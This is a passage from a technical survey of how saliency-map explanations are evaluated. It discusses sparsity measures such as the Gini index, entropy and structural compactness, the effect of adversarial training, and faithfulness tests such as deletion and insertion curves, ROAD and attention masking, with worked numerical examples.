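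Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy instead. They divide each absolute score by the total to get a share $p_i$ and compute

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy, by contrast, is lower for sparser maps. It is 0 when one element has the whole score and $\ln d$ when all $d$ scores are equal. The mask mean can also measure sparsity, but only after the scores are scaled to between 0 and 1, here by dividing by the maximum.

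| Scores | Gini index | Entropy | Mask mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy makes it easier to interpret. For the middle row, this gives 2.6, so the map is about as spread out as one with 2.6 equally important elements.

These three measures can be computed from the map alone. Effective complexity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez defined in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020), also requires the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked elements that must stay fixed so that varying all the others causes an expected error below a chosen tolerance. Others have since used the name for different quantities. According to its PyPI page, the toolkit Quantus counts the scores whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, which doesn't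 involve the model. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, removes groups of features, starting with the least salient, until the output varies too much, and then divides the number of remaining features by the total.

"Sparseness" is just as ambiguous. In Quantus it means the Gini index, while in the library *xai_evals* (2025) it means the fraction of scores that are exactly zero. By the second definition, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) has a sparseness of 0, the same as four equal nonzero scores.

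### Inputs of different size or emptiness

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) checked fifteen measures against six properties they thought a sparsity measure should have. Of the fifteen, only the Gini index had all six, which is one reason Chalasani and colleagues chose it. The more recent PQ Index also has all six, according to *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025).

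Entropy lacks one of the six properties, which is that duplicating every element should leave sparsity unchanged. If software enlarges a map by replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, the Gini index stays the same but the entropy rises by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A similar shift appears in Paissan and colleagues' tests on a classifier of environmental sounds. Plain gradient maps had an average Gini index of 0.39 on both linear and mel spectrograms, but their entropy was 5.48 on linear spectrograms and 4.53 on mel. Mel spectrograms have fewer cells, so the lower entropy doesn't mean that their maps are more concise.

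Another of the properties causes trouble for the Gini index itself. Hurley and Rickard require that adding zeros increase sparsity, which makes sense for wealth, because a country becomes more unequal when people without any money join it. For saliency maps it means that empty input counts as conciseness. If a fraction $z$ of the elements scores zero and the rest have a Gini index of $G_{\text{rest}}$, the index of the whole map is

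$$G = 1 - (1-z)(1-G_{\text{rest}}).$$

Adding four zeros to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) raises the Gini index from 0.45 to 0.725, while the entropy stays at 0.94. A black border around a photograph or silence at the end of a recording can add zeros to a saliency map in the same way. One dataset that Chalasani and colleagues used describes each mushroom by 22 properties, such as colour, encoded as 120 zeros and ones. Each mushroom has exactly 22 ones, so an Integrated Gradients map with a baseline of zeros contains at least 98 zeros, and its Gini index is at least 0.82 whatever the model has learned.

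Gini index scores are comparable only between maps of the same inputs at the same resolution, so Chalasani and colleagues report how much the index changes between two models on one dataset rather than how high it is.

Entropy and the Gini index can give opposite results on the same inputs. Listen-to-Interpret, an audio method that trains a separate decoder, has an adjustable relevance threshold. When Paissan and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.8, the entropy fell from 5.50 to 0.98, which indicates far more concentrated maps, but the Gini index also fell, from 0.25 to 0.06, which indicates more even ones. Empty maps are a likely explanation. If the software scores an all-zero map as 0 on both measures, that map counts as perfectly concentrated by entropy but perfectly even by the Gini index.

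### Sparse, small and grainy

People often call a map sparse when they mean that it is small or grainy. A small mask lets through little of the input, so its mask mean is low. In a grainy map, the salient elements are scattered rather than connected. Four masks on an 8-by-8 grid show that these properties can occur separately.

| Mask | Gini index | Entropy | Mask mean | Grainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
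| One block of 4 by 4 ones, zeros elsewhere | 0.75 | 2.77 | 0.25 | no |
| Sixteen isolated ones, zeros elsewhere | 0.75 | 2.77 | 0.25 | yes |
| 0.1 in every cell | 0 | 4.16 | 0.10 | no |
| Checkerboard of 0.5 and 1 | 0.17 | 4.10 | 0.75 | yes |

The Gini index ignores position, so it can't distinguish a block of cells from the same number of isolated cells with the same values. It also ignores scale, so a mask that multiplies every input value by 0.1 has a Gini index of 0, the same as a mask that leaves the input unchanged. For a binary mask, the Gini index is 1 minus the mask mean. For a soft mask, it can be lower but never higher. A very sparse mask therefore always has a low mean, but a mask with a low mean may not be sparse, as the uniform 0.1 mask shows.

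To measure graininess, Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, developed a score that takes position into account:

1. Keep the 20 percent of pixels with the largest absolute scores.
2. Connect them with the shortest possible network of lines, called a minimum spanning tree.
3. Divide the number of pixels by the total length of the lines, which gives a high value when the pixels lie close together.
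4. Divide by the square root of the area of the smallest convex outline around all the pixels, and multiply by a constant.

On 250 photographs and ResNet-34, the average compactness score was 265 for Grad-CAM and 116 for Integrated Gradients. The outline around the top fifth of the pixels covered about a third of the picture for Grad-CAM and nearly all of it for Integrated Gradients. Two maps from the same version of LRP had compactness scores of 161 and 125, even though their effective complexities were nearly equal at 50,172 and 50,176, practically every pixel in a 224 by 224 picture.

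Compactness correlated with the Gini index, with a coefficient of up to 0.85 for one combination of method and network. It had no consistent correlation with a deletion-based test of faithfulness or with how well a map matched the annotated object. Mesgari and colleagues present compactness as a measure of a map's legibility, though they did not test this on people. They acknowledge that the score favours blobs.

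### What makes a map concentrated or broad

Some causes of sparsity follow directly from a method's formula, but their effect in practice has to be measured. The results of Paissan and colleagues allow a comparison of six gradient-based methods on one audio classifier.

| Method | Gini index, linear spectrogram | Gini index, mel spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.39 |
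| Guided Backpropagation | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Multiplying by the input makes a map sparser regardless of the network, because Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to every element at its baseline value. If the baseline is black and 80 percent of a picture is too, the map's Gini index is at least 0.8. In the audio measurements, the index for Integrated Gradients was only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than for the plain gradient. The difference may be small because Paissan and colleagues added background noise to the recordings, which leaves few silent cells. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication, because Integrated Gradients also averages derivatives along a path.

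Guided Grad-CAM multiplies two maps, so an element needs high scores in both to score high in the product. This can make the product sparser. For example, multiplying the map (1, 2, 3, 4) by itself raises its Gini index from 0.25 to 0.42, though multiplying it by (4, 3, 2, 1) lowers the index to 0.10. On audio, the product was sparser than either factor, with a Gini index of 0.44 compared with 0.39 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.34 for Grad-CAM.

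A few extreme gradients can shrink most of a mask's values to nearly zero. Suppose that 99 of 100 pixels score 1 and one pixel scores 100. Dividing by the maximum gives the 99 pixels a value of 0.01, so the mask mean is 0.02 and the mask removes nearly everything. Capping the extreme score at 1 before dividing gives every pixel a value of 1, so the mask mean is also 1. Division preserves each pixel's share of the total, so the Gini index stays at 0.49, while the cap lowers it to 0. These numbers are hypothetical, but Smilkov and colleagues observed such extreme gradients on photographs. The section on mask size gives mask means measured on audio.

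Max pooling and ReLU concentrate the gradient inside the network. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small block, so backpropagation sends the entire derivative to that one cell. For the block (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0), with a Gini index of 0.75. If the layer averaged the block instead, each cell would get 0.25 and the index would be 0. An inactive ReLU unit passes back a gradient of zero. If half the units in every layer were active, independently, only 1 in 32 paths through five layers would carry any gradient.

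The argument so far is derived for single layers and paths. That the finished map is sparse for the same reason is an inference, because each pixel feeds into many filters and at least one open path nearly always leads back to it. The audio measurements give this inference little support. Guided Backpropagation closes more paths than the plain gradient does, yet the two methods had the same Gini index. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input on which different units are active, which might be expected to spread the scores out, but its maps were at least as sparse as those of the plain gradient. However, averaging can either spread scores out or concentrate them. It splits a derivative that moves back and forth between two cells, but it also cancels derivatives that keep changing sign, so that the steady ones dominate. The section on architecture and training describes experiments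 with smooth activation functions, which are more direct evidence.

Skipped cells may have a similar effect. In ResNets, some shortcut connections read only every second cell in each direction. Mesgari and colleagues suspect that these shortcuts explain why the maps from one version of LRP broke up into isolated clusters on ResNet-34 but not on VGG-16.

Grad-CAM maps are broad partly because they start from a coarse grid. On a 7 by 7 grid, the smallest highlight is one cell, or 1,024 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide, whereas a gradient map can highlight a single pixel. When only one cell is active, enlarging the map barely changes its Gini index. The index starts at 0.98, stays there if the cell is copied into a block of pixels, and falls only to 0.96 if bilinear interpolation spreads the highlight into neighbouring cells. Much of the breadth behind Grad-CAM's index of 0.34 is therefore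 probably present before the map is enlarged. This is plausible because each cell in a late layer responds to a wide area of the input, so one sound or object activates several cells.

The breadth of a map also affects which tests suit it. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions when it tests maps of the Grad-CAM type, because these maps are too coarse to test by removing single pixels. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) criticise an existing test of why a network preferred one class to another, because the test's threshold assumes that many pixels score zero. On dense maps, such as those some transformer methods produce, the test may alter only a small part of the salient region.

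### Adversarial training

All of these effects can make a map sparser without changing what the model has learned. Chalasani and colleagues instead changed the training. They used adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a slightly altered version that makes the model's error as large as possible, given that each element can change by at most $\varepsilon$.

Their theory covers one-layer models, $F(x) = A(w \cdot x)$, where $A$ is a differentiable function such as the sigmoid. Written out, their exact formula for Integrated Gradients on these models is

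$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\,\frac{w_i(x_i - x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j - x'_j)}.$$

At each point on the path from the baseline, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ times the slope of $A$. That slope is the same for every element, so it doesn't affect each element's share of the total. Sparse weights therefore produce sparse maps. It remains to show that adversarial training makes the weights sparse.

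Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the loss be $g(-y\, w\cdot x)$ for a convex function $g$ that never decreases, as in logistic regression. The worst alteration moves every element by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that counts against the correct label. The loss then becomes

$$g\Big(\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y\, w\cdot x\Big).$$

Chalasani and colleagues shift each feature so that its average is $a_i$ for one label and $-a_i$ for the other. The size of $a_i$ is the strength of the feature, that is, how well it predicts the label. Their theorem concerns the average effect of one step of gradient descent. For a feature that has a nonzero weight and is independent of the other features once the label is known, the size of the weight changes by at most

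$$\bar{g}'\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\bar{g}'$ is the average slope of the loss and $\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ is the sign of the weight. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and that both weights have the correct sign. A feature of strength 0.05 has a limit of $-0.05\,\bar{g}'$, so its weight shrinks on average. A feature of strength 0.3 has a limit of $+0.2\,\bar{g}'$, so its weight can still grow. In ordinary training $\varepsilon$ is 0, and the limit for the weak feature is positive too.

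The theorem describes one average training step, not the final weights, and it doesn't apply to deep networks. It does suggest a comparison with L1 regularization, a standard way to get sparse weights, which adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to the loss. Adversarial training instead puts this sum inside the loss function. With a logistic loss, it therefore shrinks the weights less as the predictions become confidently correct, while the L1 penalty keeps shrinking them at the same rate.

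Chalasani and colleagues trained models on five datasets either normally, adversarially or with L1 regularization. They computed Integrated Gradients maps and compared the average Gini index of the maps from the adversarially trained and L1-regularized models with that of the maps from the normally trained model.

| Dataset (model) | Adversarial: Gini gain | Adversarial: accuracy loss | L1: Gini gain | L1: accuracy loss |
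|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (deep network) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing (deep network) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (deep network) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom, table (logistic regression) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase, table (logistic regression) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

For logistic regression, adversarial training and L1 regularization had nearly the same effect on sparsity, as the theory suggests, and on Spambase L1 regularization reduced accuracy less. In the deep networks, adversarial training increased the Gini index 4 to 15 times as much as L1 regularization did. Adversarial training also produced larger gains with DeepSHAP, a method that combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. The gains were 0.06 compared with 0.007 for L1 regularization on MNIST, and 0.08 compared with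 0.003 on Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 was enough to produce the effect.

A gain of 0.06 on handwritten digits is larger than it looks. If 80 percent of the pixels are black and score zero under every model, the index among the remaining pixels must rise by 0.3 to raise the overall index by 0.06. But the accuracy loss of 4.7 percent on Fashion-MNIST is not negligible. Chalasani and colleagues infer from the weak effect of L1 regularization that sparse maps of deep networks need not come from sparse weights, but they have no theory of what else causes the sparsity. They measured only sparsity and accuracy, so their results don't show that the sparser maps are more faithful.

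For one-layer models, adversarial training is also provably equivalent to training for maps that are stable in one sense. Suppose that training adds a penalty for the largest total score that Integrated Gradients can assign to the change in loss between an input and any point within $\varepsilon$ of it. The penalised loss then exactly equals the adversarial loss.

Later compactness results from Mesgari and colleagues imply that a higher Gini index can't show whether a map has become easier to read or just has fewer dots that are still scattered. They also found that the compactness of Integrated Gradients maps differed by less than 5 percent among ResNet-34, VGG-16 and a network trained without labels, so the choice of network made little difference on this measure.

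### Sparse maps and sparse models

*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a study of maps for climate models, gives the usual reason for wanting sparse maps: a few prominent features are easier to interpret and may contain less noise. That is a good reason only if the model itself relies on few features.

For the input $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients can produce the same map for two different models. Model A adds up all four inputs, while model B outputs the first input and ignores the others. Both get the map $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, which has a Gini index of 0.75. This map includes everything that matters to model B, but it leaves out three inputs that matter to model A, each of which would raise the output from 1 to 2 if it changed from 0 to 1. Max pooling can also hide causes, because the gradient goes to only one of two nearly equal cells, even though either alone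 would have produced nearly the same output.

Someone who has been refused a loan and wants a short, complete list of reasons needs a sparse model, not just a sparse map. The results on the two tabular datasets provide some evidence that adversarial training can produce such a model. On the mushroom data, several features with considerable average scores in the normally trained model had scores near zero in the adversarially trained model. For logistic regression, such scores directly reflect the model's weights. For the deep networks, Chalasani and colleagues showed only that the maps became sparser.

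An algorithm can also make a map sparser without running the model. Bhatt and colleagues designed algorithms that do this by combining several maps of one prediction into a map whose entropy is no higher than that of any of them. The algorithms change the scores only where this lowers the entropy. But Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a map with equal scores everywhere can be faithful. For model A and the input $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, equal scores are correct, so any sparser map would misstate the contributions.

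We have to run a model on changed inputs to tell whether it is sparse or dense. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose varying one feature at a time to find those that never affect the output, then counting the features for which this result disagrees with the zeros in the map. At the input $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the count is three for model A and zero for model B. Their original definition of effective complexity also separates the models, because keeping the output steady requires fixing all four inputs of model A but only one of model B. The version in Quantus, which counts scores above a threshold, gives 1 for both.

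## Tests that remove or keep parts of the input

If a saliency map ranks the right elements first, removing those elements should lower the model's score more than removing others. These tests keep the model's weights fixed and alter only the input, so they take little enough compute to run on thousands of maps. Their main weakness is that altering an image can change the network's output for reasons unrelated to the evidence removed.

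### Deletion and insertion curves

The most popular of these tests come from *RISE* (2018), which also introduced a method, RISE, that builds saliency maps by showing the model many randomly masked copies of an image. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency score to the lowest.
2. Replace them in that order, a few at a time, with a fill value such as black.
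3. Record the class score for each altered image, which gives the deletion curve.
4. Compute the area under the curve. A low area is good, because it means that the score fell early.

The insertion test starts from an image without detail, such as a heavily blurred copy, and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here a high area is good. If $M_k$ is the binary mask that marks the pixels handled in the first $k$ of $N$ steps and $r$ is the fill image, the altered images are

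$$x^{(k)}_{\text{del}} = x \odot (1 - M_k) + r \odot M_k, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}} = x \odot M_k + r \odot (1 - M_k),$$

and the area under either curve is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}.$$

Suppose that an image has three regions that add 0.6 (A), 0.3 (B) and 0.1 (C) to the score, and that the fill adds nothing.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
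|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.67 |
| B, A, C | 1, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.43 | 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1 | 0.57 |

The correct ranking scores better on both tests. Some versions, including the formula in *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), leave out the starting image and average the remaining scores. This lowers the first deletion area from 0.33 to 0.17 but doesn't change the order of the two rankings.

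The two areas in each row add up to 1 only because this score is a simple sum. If A or B alone were enough for a score of 1, the ranking A, B, C would have a deletion area of 0.50 and an insertion area of 0.83. If both were necessary, the areas would be 0.17 and 0.50. No ranking could do better in either case, so we can't judge a map by its area alone, but we can use areas to compare maps of the same prediction.

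Both tests also depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the same value to every pixel of a bird's wing provides no order for removing them. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains image classifiers in terms of whole object parts, points out that the tests therefore favour maps concentrated on the few pixels a model is most sensitive to.

### Pixel flipping and infidelity

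Deletion is a variant of an older test called pixel flipping. As *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes it, each step changes the next pixel in the ranking to zero or a random value, and a steeper drop in the score indicates a better map. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) extended the idea from pixels to regions. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average drop from the original score:

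$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

where $L$ is the number of steps. For the three regions it is 0.625 with the ranking A, B, C and 0.55 with B, A, C, and higher is better.

The 2015 paper also removes the least relevant regions first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. If both tests use the same fill, this produces the same images as insertion, in the opposite order. The average gap between the two removal curves is 0.25 for the ranking A, B, C and 0.10 for B, A, C. According to the paper, the gap depends on the map, the classifier and how the image is altered, so a small gap may not be due to the map.

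Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats a map $\phi$ as a prediction of how the output will respond to a change $I$ in the input. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

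Lower infidelity is better. If each change removes one of the three regions at random, the map (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an infidelity of 0. The map (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) ranks the regions in the same order, so it has the same deletion area, but its infidelity is 0.022.

The user must choose the distribution of $I$, and this choice can determine which method scores best. Take the earlier model $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3)$ at the input (2, 1, 0). Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.005, which the plain gradient predicts almost exactly. Integrated Gradients predicts a fall of 0.015 once we divide its attributions by each input's distance from the baseline to give output per unit of input. If we instead set the whole input to zero, Integrated Gradients predicts the fall in output exactly, by completeness, while the gradient predicts less than a third of it. Infidelity therefore favours sensitivity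 maps when the changes are small and contribution maps when inputs are removed. The 2019 paper shows more generally that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of $I$.

### Off-distribution inputs

The main objection to all these tests is that removing pixels produces off-distribution inputs, images unlike any in the training data. When a network trained on ordinary photographs is given one full of black dots, its score may fall because the dots are unfamiliar rather than because they cover what it relied on. A map that scatters its highest values across the picture could then get a better deletion area than one that correctly marks a compact region.

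Results in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) are consistent with this objection. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion area of eleven existing methods, 0.039 compared with 0.102 for Grad-CAM. It also had the worst insertion area, 0.098 compared with 0.453 for Grad-CAM. Blacking out scattered pixels quickly destroys a prediction, but adding scattered pixels from the photograph to a black background rarely restores one. Another possible explanation is that Integrated Gradients finds pixels that the network needs but that are not enough by themselves.

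Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image in a ResNet50's internal features. On average, 80 percent of the insertion area came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion area came from images close to it. They argue that insertion therefore mostly rewards maps that quickly bring the altered image close to the training data. This would explain why, on ResNet50, insertion ranked methods similarly whatever the fill, though the rankings varied more on a vision transformer.

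### Choices that change the scores

The fill can determine the best ranking even for a linear model, as Picard and colleagues proved. Take the logit $x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3$ at (2, 1, 0). Setting the inputs to zero one at a time lowers it by 2, 1 and 0, the order given by gradient times input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes it by 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the third input has the largest effect, as in the plain gradient. (This noise raises the logit, so the ranking that keeps the logit lowest would put the smallest weights first, but it would still depend only on the weights.)

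Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on ResNet50 using 11 fills, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed considerably from fill to fill. No fill both removed the evidence and kept the image close to the training data. The network also confidently assigned classes to some images that contained only fill.

Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve the problem either. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a generative model will replace the missing snow with more snow, so the score stays high and the test penalises a correct map. Picard and colleagues propose filling the gaps with an image optimised so that the features entering the network's last layer are zero. This gave a better trade-off than the other fills, but a separate image must be made for each network.

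A blurred fill is less strange than black but leaves colours and large shapes visible. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred fill for both tests, averaging over 23-by-23-pixel windows in images 224 pixels wide. The network may still recognise the class in the blurred image, so *FRInGe* rescales each curve between the network's confidence on the blurred image and on the original.

Researchers also vary the size of the region they remove at each step. The 2015 paper on region perturbation used squares of 9 by 9 pixels filled with random values, according to *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020). *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) used black squares 3 pixels wide. Large squares make the test less sensitive to differences between nearby pixels in a pixel-level map, while small squares create more edges for the same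 removed area.

The difference between two rankings can look much smaller in probabilities than in logits. If the contributions of regions A, B and C are multiplied by 10, they add up to a logit of 10, and the two rankings' deletion areas are still 0.33 and 0.43 as fractions of the starting logit. If a sigmoid then converts the logits to probabilities, the areas become 0.821 and 0.827, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high logits and removing A lowers the probability only from almost 1 to 0.98. *RISE* uses probabilities, while Picard and colleagues use logits.

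When the model misclassifies an input, the result also depends on which class's score the test records. Suppose a map explains a mistaken prediction of "benign", but the test records the score for the true class, "malignant". Removing the highlighted evidence may raise that score, in which case a faithful map would fail the deletion test.

Deletion areas also depend heavily on the model's initial confidence. In the three-region example, halving every contribution halves the deletion area from 0.33 to 0.17, although the map is no more faithful. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured this dependence for 600 pedestrians that a detector had found in two sets of driving videos. The rank correlation between deletion area and initial detection strength was 0.70 in one set and 0.82 in the other. Comparing deletion areas between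 confident and uncertain predictions is therefore misleading. Dividing each curve by its starting value, as *Keeping Parts Honest* does, removes the difference in scale, but the result is unstable when the starting value is close to zero.

### ROAD

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, reply to the off-distribution objection with a fill that is harder to notice. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

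$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If some neighbours are missing too, their equations are linked, so ROAD solves them together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

Rong and colleagues were also concerned that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For instance, if a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the side with the object. Blacking out that side removes the object, but the position of the black area still gives the answer. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, $x'$ the filled image and $I$ mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Then

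$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how well a new model could classify the filled images. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. With a single fill colour, the mask is easy to read off the image, so the last term is nearly zero and the left side includes all of the mask's own information, $I(C; M)$, which can be large. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only the masks reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network that saw the full images.

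This leak mainly affects retraining tests, where a new model can learn to use the shapes. For a fixed model, interpolation mainly helps by making the altered images look less strange. Rong and colleagues compared eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three averaged versions of each. They used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, to measure how well different tests agreed on the order of the methods.

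| Tests compared | Fixed fill colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, fixed model | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Most and least relevant first, retrained models | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Fixed and retrained models, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Fixed and retrained models, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When models were retrained and removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants if the most relevant pixels were removed first, but best if the least relevant were removed first. With interpolation instead of a fixed colour, it ranked best in both orders. Interpolation also gave nearly the same ranking with and without retraining, so Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from more than an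 hour to 33 seconds.

The higher agreement shows that the fill colour had caused much of the earlier conflict, but the new ranking could still be wrong, because the tests now share the same interpolation. Interpolation probably introduces its own bias. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so if a map removes isolated pixels, interpolating from their neighbours restores most of what was there. Removing a solid block destroys much more. ROAD may therefore disadvantage grainy maps in the deletion test, even when the network really relies on the scattered pixels. Rong and colleagues report that some inconsistencies remain, and add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

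### A case study on breast MRI

Transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention, so a test can remove a patch by blocking attention to it instead of painting over it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares this attention masking with three ordinary fills on 116 breast MRI scans, using a model that classifies scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The black and white fills lie outside the scans' range of intensities, and the third fill uses each scan's own lowest intensity. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients.

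| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM did no better than random patch removal with black fill, but it did clearly better with attention masking. Black fill apparently damages the scan so badly that the order in which patches are removed hardly matters. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the two best methods changes with the fill, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlap under every fill, so the change may be due to chance.

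They prefer attention masking and attribute the poor results of fixed fills to off-distribution artefacts. The table supports this for black fill but less so for fixed fills in general, because filling with the scan's lowest intensity separated Grad-CAM from random order by 0.153, almost as much as the 0.176 with attention masking. A test that separates methods more widely also isn't necessarily more accurate, since it could be separating them by something other than faithfulness.

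Poolpol and colleagues made a second choice that affected Grad-CAM more. They averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, for a fair comparison with attention-based maps, some of which are the same for every class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336, level with the best, to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of random order. They infer that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from using class information. However, they also used absolute gradients for the averaged maps, which count evidence against a class as evidence for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class information.

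The classifier was right on only 57 percent of the test scans. Faithfulness can still be tested, since a map can accurately describe a poor model, but the choice between the predicted and the true class affects the other 43 percent of the scans.

### Maps optimised for the tests

If insertion and deletion areas really measure faithfulness, the most direct way to get a faithful map is to optimise them. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to do this in April 2026. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, developed a similar method, Ra-NEM, in October. It trains a second network to produce maps for a fixed classifier:

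1. The second network takes the classifier's internal activations and gives every pixel a score.
2. The training program adds random noise to the scores, chooses a number $k$ at random and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels.
3. It replaces the other pixels with black, blur or noise, again at random.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted.

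Since every $k$ is equally likely, the average probability in step 4 estimates the insertion area. Keeping or dropping a pixel is a binary choice with no useful derivative, so the program uses the derivative of a sigmoid instead.

Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Their score is the area under the insertion curve, using a blurred fill, minus the area under the deletion curve, using a black fill.

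| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.158 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.325 |

Ra-NEM had the highest score on three of the four classifiers and ranked fifth of nine methods on VGG16. It also did well on a related measure that it wasn't trained on directly. Changing ResNet50's prediction required blacking out 17 percent of the image with Ra-NEM, compared with 24 percent with RISE and 31 percent with Integrated Gradients.

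The ranking of the other methods still depends on the fill. On ConvNeXt, Integrated Gradients beats RISE in the table. But when both areas use the same fill, RISE does better with black (0.267 to 0.191), blur (0.198 to 0.160) and noise (0.266 to 0.138).

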